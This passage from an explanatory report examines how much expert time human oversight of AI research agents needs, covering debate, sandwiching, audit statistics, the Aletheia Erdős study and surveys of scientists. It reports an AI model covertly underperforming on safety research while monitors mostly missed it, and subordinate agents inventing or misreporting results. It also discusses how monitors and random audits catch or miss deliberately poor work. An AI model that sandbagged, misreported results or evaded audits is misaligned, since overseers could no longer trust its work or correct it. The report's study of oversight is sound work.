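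Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans but still needed human guidance. According to Maier, however, the ratings came from two AI judges that read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. If the ratings do measure rigour, they are better evidence that replication procedures improve it than that agents are more rigorous than humans.

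### Can non-experts judge with AI help?

Less specialised people can also save expert time by making the judgement themselves with help from AI. Bowman and colleagues tested this in their sandwiching experiment, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that such experiments measure success by how far the non-expert with AI help falls short of an expert.

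Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model did better than either the model or people working alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Their less encouraging explanation for the original result is that many people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

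This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on the others. Together they score

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.80$$

which is better than the model's 75%, even though the person never detected a mistake in an unfamiliar subject. As models learn more, people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't, and the advantage will shrink.

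Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own with an older GPT-4 model and found no overall advantage for the methods they tested. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Debate lets a judge hear both sides of a question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about little-known science and technology. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts served as judges. In the main comparison, their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

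Accuracy began below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debate made people only slightly more accurate than guessing between two claims, which would give 50%. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%, which is still far too low for someone deciding whether to publish a result. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

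*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used games between AI models to estimate how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised model widens. It measured the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points weaker can expect to score about 9%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code, and the rates fell further as the supervised model got stronger. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because finding a hidden flaw is closer to what a supervisor of a long project has to do.

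Sandwiching requires expert grading, which would take many hours for long projects. If researchers tried a method on 42 projects and an expert needed 50 hours to grade each one, the grading would take 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Using planted errors takes less time because the researchers know where they are, but human reviewers still had to check all 500 in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

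That effort is worthwhile if many later projects can use the same method. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments, so supervisors cannot yet choose a method tested for this purpose.

### When the reviewers share a blind spot

The main objection to all these methods is that an AI reviewer may fail on the same cases as the agent. In the 936-study experiment, about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that reviewers from the same model families had the same blind spots. Schwartz's three models came from different companies but still missed some of the same terms.

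Counting reviewers can therefore be misleading. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have an average correlation $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent reviewers they are worth is

$$n_{\rm eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation were 0.4, for example, nine reviewers would be worth only about two independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than three.

Deliberately poor work is also a problem because it may leave no obvious evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

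Supervisors can reduce these risks by using a reviewer from another model family and having it run the work as well as read about it. In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer from a different family reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. Diversity may also help when reviewers confer. In the debate experiments, judges who were in the minority often gave up a correct answer in panels of similar judges, but this pattern reversed in diverse panels.

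Telling one agent to check another's results can also be effective. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reading the logs found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check, had caught all five. This count excludes any cases the researchers missed.

Running the code again would not have exposed Schwartz's wrong jet functions, since the program would have given the same wrong answer. To catch errors like that, someone with the relevant knowledge has to check a sample of the work the AI reviewers passed.

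### How many cases should an expert audit?

Suppose an expert audits $n$ randomly chosen cases that the AI reviewers accepted. If a proportion $p$ of all accepted cases contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in the sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent cases audited, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
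|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the expert finds no errors in 60 cases, the bound is about 5%. One error raises it to 7.7%, and the expert would then have to review 93 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 5%.

Auditing a sample of unflagged sessions limits how much bad work gets through, but it is a weak test of the monitor. In the earlier example, 23 of the 821 unflagged sessions (2.8%) had a serious problem. An audit of 60 of them would have an 18% chance of finding nothing, even though the monitor had missed 46% of the problems. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of serious errors, the expert would have to test it on 60 cases that each contain a known serious error, and it would have to catch all of them.

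The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only half, the bound after 60 clean audits is 9.7%, and lowering it to 5% takes 119 clean audits.

In the example, the expert would read 239 sessions instead of 1,000, counting the 179 flagged sessions and the 60 audited ones. Auditing 60 sessions at half an hour each would take 30 hours, but auditing 60 whole projects at 50 hours each would take 3,000. For long projects, the expert would therefore have to audit individual claims or decisions instead.

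But claims from the same project aren't independent, because one wrong assumption can make many of them wrong. Suppose the 60 claims come from six projects, ten from each, and the correlation between errors within a project is 0.3. The 60 claims would then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the bound would be 17%. It is therefore better to spread the sample over many projects.

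Choosing cases at random for expert review gives some protection against deliberately poor work, provided the agent can't predict which ones will be chosen. The expert also has to check the raw data, since a dishonest summary could hide the same problem from both the monitor and the expert. A new agent or monitor may make different mistakes, so an old audit is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

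## Are scientists outside machine learning a bottleneck for oversight?

Monitors and audits reduce how much experts have to read but don't eliminate the reading. Whether experts' time is the bottleneck depends on what else is scarce. A laboratory that is already behind on its experiments gains little from faster checking, and a professor who easily keeps up with three agents may mainly want more computing power.

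### A claim that can fail

Expert time is a *bottleneck* if spending money on more of it would add more trustworthy agent work than spending the same amount on computing power, better models or laboratory capacity.

Suppose a research group can afford $A$ agent hours a week and has $E$ hours of expert time. Each agent hour needs $r$ hours of checking. The laboratory can test the results of $L$ agent hours. The amount of trustworthy work is then

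$$W = \min\left(A,\ \frac{E}{r},\ L\right)$$

With 1,000 agent hours, 10 expert hours, a checking rate of 0.025 and a laboratory that could handle 2,000 agent hours, $W$ is 400. Expert time is the limit, so ten more expert hours would double the output. Beyond 25 expert hours, computing power becomes the limit. If the laboratory could test the results of only 100 agent hours, hiring more experts would not increase the output.

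A better model can reduce $r$, and halving $r$ has the same effect as doubling $E$. A group that is short of experts could therefore gain most by paying for a better model, in which case its bottleneck would be the model by the definition above.

None of the studies below directly compares expert time with other resources. A direct test would give some groups extra expert hours and others computing credits or laboratory time of equal value, then count the results that pass independent checks. The evidence consists of a few sorting exercises and scientists' accounts of their own work.

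### Sorting answers to 700 problems

The best record of experts sorting AI output comes from mathematics. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that their team could not have checked 700 answers by hand. Aletheia therefore included a verifier that discarded most of the proofs before any person looked at them.

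| Stage | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Verifier considered the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians, mostly from other specialties, screened the answers | 27 |
| Domain experts confirmed a correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. People graded 40 answers for each new result.

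The burden on domain experts was much smaller. Mathematicians from other specialties removed 87% of the 212 answers, which left the experts with five or six candidates per new result. The first screening was quick, and Feng and colleagues accept that this may have made it less accurate, so it could have discarded some good solutions.

These figures don't measure how well Aletheia proves theorems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 successes were on problems somebody had already solved, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

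The longest step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, which was harder than checking the proofs. The team first counted nine new solutions, then cut the number to five as it found earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number at four. A Lean proof would not have helped with two of the problems. One had been settled by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question of Erdős's. For the other, Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written, but outside experts found that Erdős's wording was flawed.

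Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five results would make a research paper, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems. The problems had stayed open because they were obscure, so expert attention was already scarce. The agent saved expert time only if checking its answers took less time than solving the problems would have, and the team did not report how long the checking took.

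Larger experiments produce more to check. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open problems from recent papers, which yielded a few hundred solutions. The researchers sent these to the people who had posed the problems. This is a good way to find the right expert, since the person who posed a problem usually knows what would count as an answer, but it gives people work they did not ask for. Assuming 300 solutions and five hours to check each one, they would need 1,500 hours in total.

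### What scientists say about checking

Evidence from everyday use covers many more people but much shorter tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's models. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

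We would expect this if experts' attention mattered most on difficult work, but a follow-up doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong. Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a news summary of the study, reports that the rate was highest for writing, at 38%, compared with 34% for both research software and analysing evidence and theory. Many of the writing requests were presumably about wording. The data also don't include checks that scientists made by reading an answer or running the code themselves.

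OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. The most common difficulty, named by 45.4%, was the time it takes to check and correct the output. Yet they estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, and 2.8 times as fast when writing research software. If those estimates include checking time, checking reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it.

The estimates could easily be too high. Xu (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The participants had signed up for free access to OpenAI's models, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. OpenAI also classified the messages automatically, and nobody read them to confirm the labels.

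These scientists rarely delegated long tasks. OpenAI reports that in the summer of 2026, tasks that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field and 3.5% of requests from everyone else. Correcting a paragraph or a plotting script is quite different from judging two weeks of an agent's decisions.

For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about what they would need before trusting an agent with their research. Several already checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that a researcher may need to know which sources an agent left out and whether it followed the requested method. Finding an omitted source takes longer than checking a cited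 one, because the reviewer has to know the literature or search it again. Ai2 did not ask how long these checks take, and it recruited the interviewees from a network built in its earlier surveys.

Checking also took up most of the human effort in most of the software projects that Li and colleagues collected, but a good programmer could have done many of the checks because they compared a new program with an old one. So even when checking takes up most of the human effort, a project may not be short of domain experts.

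### Laboratories and the backlog of ideas

In much of science, settling whether a hypothesis is true takes an experiment, not just expert approval. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists and concludes that AI is moving bottlenecks towards physical experiments and validation. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

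The same survey suggests that checking AI output does not yet take up most of scientists' working time. Respondents saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking, but a quarter of seven hours is only about an hour and three quarters. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and few respondents were probably supervising agents for days at a time.

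Differences in expectations between fields are also consistent with a shortage of laboratories. OpenAI's survey asked scientists to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Zhidongxi reports that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected AI to cut this to three years or less, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. Each group was small, since the survey had about 250 respondents across seven fields.

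Automation will not remove the delay soon. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that cells and chemical reactions need time no matter how many robots are available.

One of Google DeepMind's examples shows what laboratory experiments contribute. The microbiologist José Penadés spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, it produced five explanations in two days and ranked the right one first. Penadés could recognise it as right because his team had already done the experiments.

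In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. An expert asked to approve the agent's list before the tests might have rejected the drugs that worked. However, five drugs are far too few to compare the judgement of people and agents, and Google DeepMind selected this example, which is a success for its own product.

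Expert time may also be in short supply when the backlog is growing, because an expert who recognises a hopeless idea saves an experiment. Suppose an agent proposes 200 hypotheses, of which 10% are right, and the laboratory can test 20 a month. Testing 20 at random would confirm about two. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each hypothesis and could choose 20 of which 30% were right, the laboratory would confirm six. Without the expert, it would need three times the capacity to confirm as many. Whether this gain justifies 50 hours of an expert's time depends on how well the expert can predict experimental results, and Peltz's experience suggests that this can be hard.

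Expert time and laboratory capacity are therefore partial substitutes, which the formula with the minimum does not account for. A laboratory with a long queue may benefit more from a good judge of hypotheses than from another technician. It would benefit less from someone who checks every line of an agent's code, since many of the resulting hypotheses would never be tested.

### Ways to need fewer experts

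Fields where a computer can check the results can produce a great deal with little expert time. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August 2026, all with Lean certificates. Proofs in ordinary language need much more expert attention. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, AI systems had a week to solve ten unpublished research problems, and a majority of expert assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia.

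Even with certificates, mathematicians still have to understand the results and decide which of them matter. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns in Google DeepMind's article of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. With certificates, the shortage would be of people to read the results rather than to check them, which would slow the use of the results without making them less trustworthy.

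Experts can also record their judgement in a form that many projects can reuse. Google DeepMind describes "skills", which are often just text files with instructions for an agent on how to do a task and what to produce. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist there, has turned parts of her research process into such files. If an expert spends 40 hours on instructions and tests, and each project that uses them needs five fewer hours of review, the time saved equals the time spent after eight projects.

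In the Erdős study, Aletheia often misread problems because nobody had given it the definitions on the database's website, so it confused different valid meanings of the same technical term. Supplying those definitions once would probably have prevented many of the 50 correct but meaningless answers, but it would not have helped where Erdős had worded the problem badly. Written rules can also fail, as the 0.27 patch in CLAX-PT showed.

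Newer models may need less correction. METR's pilot and OpenAI's rising success rates both suggest this, but neither shows how many silent errors remained. It would be more informative to repeat Schwartz's calculation with a current model, log the hours, and use the known errors as a checklist.

The total amount of checking can rise even if each agent hour needs less of it. The expert hours required are $r$ times the number of agent hours, so if $r$ halves and agent hours quadruple, the expert hours required double. The rapid growth in long Codex tasks makes such an increase plausible.

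### How many agents can the available experts cover?

The 200-hour example in the cost model used half an hour of review for every 20 agent hours, or 0.025 expert hours per agent hour. At that rate, an expert who gives 10 hours a week can cover 400 agent hours, or about 2.4 agents running continuously.

| Expert hours per agent hour | Agent hours covered by 10 expert hours | Agents running continuously |
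|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (ten times lower) | 4,000 | 24 |
| 0.025 (cost model) | 400 | 2.4 |
| 0.15–0.18 (Schwartz) | 56–67 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 0.25 (ten times higher) | 40 | 0.24 |

The lowest rate is half an hour of review for every 200 agent hours, which is realistic only when nearly all the checking is automated. At the highest rate, a single agent running day and night would need 42 hours of attention a week, more than a full-time job. Schwartz's rate is a minimum, because it assumes his agent was never idle.

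Schwartz's rate is probably a better guide than 0.025 for research without a reference answer, because the 0.025 covers only the periodic reviews. Adding three minutes of reading per agent hour and three hours to diagnose each error, as in the variations on the cost model, brings the total to 0.15. That total is close to Schwartz's rate partly by luck, since the added numbers were illustrative, but modest additions like these can multiply the expert time by six.

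Across all of science, the supply of experts looks large. Zhidongxi reports that 20,000 researchers had joined OpenAI's academic programme by mid-November. If each supervised agents for 10 hours a week at the model's rate, they could cover about 48,000 agents running continuously. If each agent hour required 0.15 hours of supervision, they could cover about 8,000.

But experts are not interchangeable. A geneticist can't check a jet function, and most particle physicists have never worked on the Sudakov shoulder. Suppose 50 people know a specialty well enough to catch a wrong frame, and each has 10 hours a week to spare. Together they could cover 119 agents at the model's rate, but only about 20 at 0.15 expert hours per agent hour. OpenAI's researchers each ran about 46 agent hours per working day in October. At that pace, about 15 people could generate as much work as all 50 specialists could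 check at the 0.15 rate.

Expert time is therefore most likely to be the bottleneck in narrow theoretical specialties with no reference program and no formal proof. In experimental biology and chemistry, the bottleneck is more likely to be laboratories. Domain experts hardly seem scarce for translating old software or formalising known mathematics, because a few of them can specify what a machine then checks millions of times.

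### What the hours cost

At an assumed $100 an hour, expert time costs $2.50 per agent hour at the model's rate and $15 to $18 at Schwartz's. A specialist who charges $300 an hour would cost three times as much. The 50 to 60 hours of expert time for a project like Schwartz's would cost $5,000 to $6,000 at $100 an hour and $15,000 to $18,000 at $300.

Carlini's compiler gives a rough figure for the cost of computing. Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would have run for 5,376 hours, so the $20,000 of computing cost at least $3.70 per agent hour, and more if some agents were idle. If review costs $100 an hour, the model's rate of review would cost less than the computing, while Schwartz's rate could cost four or five times as much. A group in his position would save more by halving the hours of review than by halving the price of computing.

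Expert supervision becomes a bottleneck, rather than just another cost, when money can't quickly bring in more of the right people. A group can rent a thousand more processors within hours, but in a specialty of 50 people, a higher fee mostly moves experts' attention from one project to another. The experts would also have to give up some of their own research, which an hourly fee may not make up for.

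Some reviewers may meet the demand for their time by delegating work to AI. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or prohibit this. Someone who pays for expert review may therefore get partly the judgement of another model, which shares the agent's blind spots and can miss the errors the expert was supposed to catch.

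### Who trains the next experts?

The projects that agents do well, such as Schwartz's calculation, are often the ones students used to learn from. If professors routinely give these projects to agents, fewer people may gain the experience that let Schwartz spot the incorrect jet functions.

Google DeepMind warns in its article that agents could "de-skill new generations of scientists" before they develop the judgement to use agents well. It suggests that graduate training may need periods without agents, much as mathematics students still prove known theorems unaided. It also expects junior scientists to worry that their institutions will spend money on computing instead of staff. These are the opinions of people who build agents, and the article offers no data on whether skills are declining.

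One of the 17 people Ai2 interviewed, an early-career biologist, deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person who produced it learned nothing. Some scientists evidently take the problem seriously enough to give up speed, but two interviews can't show how common that is or whether it works.

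A fall in the number of trainees would take many years to shrink the expert workforce. In a specialty with 300 experts whose careers last 30 years, ten retire each year and ten newcomers replace them. If the number of new students halved today and training took six years, the specialty would still have 300 experts after six years and would fall to 250 over the following ten. Models are changing far faster than this, so a drop in trainees is unlikely to limit oversight in the next few years. Rebuilding the workforce would be equally slow if oversight still needed those experts.

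The quality of reviewers could change sooner. A student who starts a doctorate now may be supervising agents within a year or two, perhaps without having done a long calculation alone. In the Python experiment, skill in the subject seemed to help reviewers, but experience with agents did not. If the same is true in physics or biology, practice at supervising agents will not replace practice at the subject.

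Checking an agent's work may also be good training. Students could learn a lot from looking for the mistake in a plausible derivation, particularly if they then had to fix it themselves. Universities could test this by having some students do a project by hand and others supervise an agent on the same project, then giving both groups unfamiliar agent logs with known errors. The group that found more of the errors would be better prepared to supervise agents.
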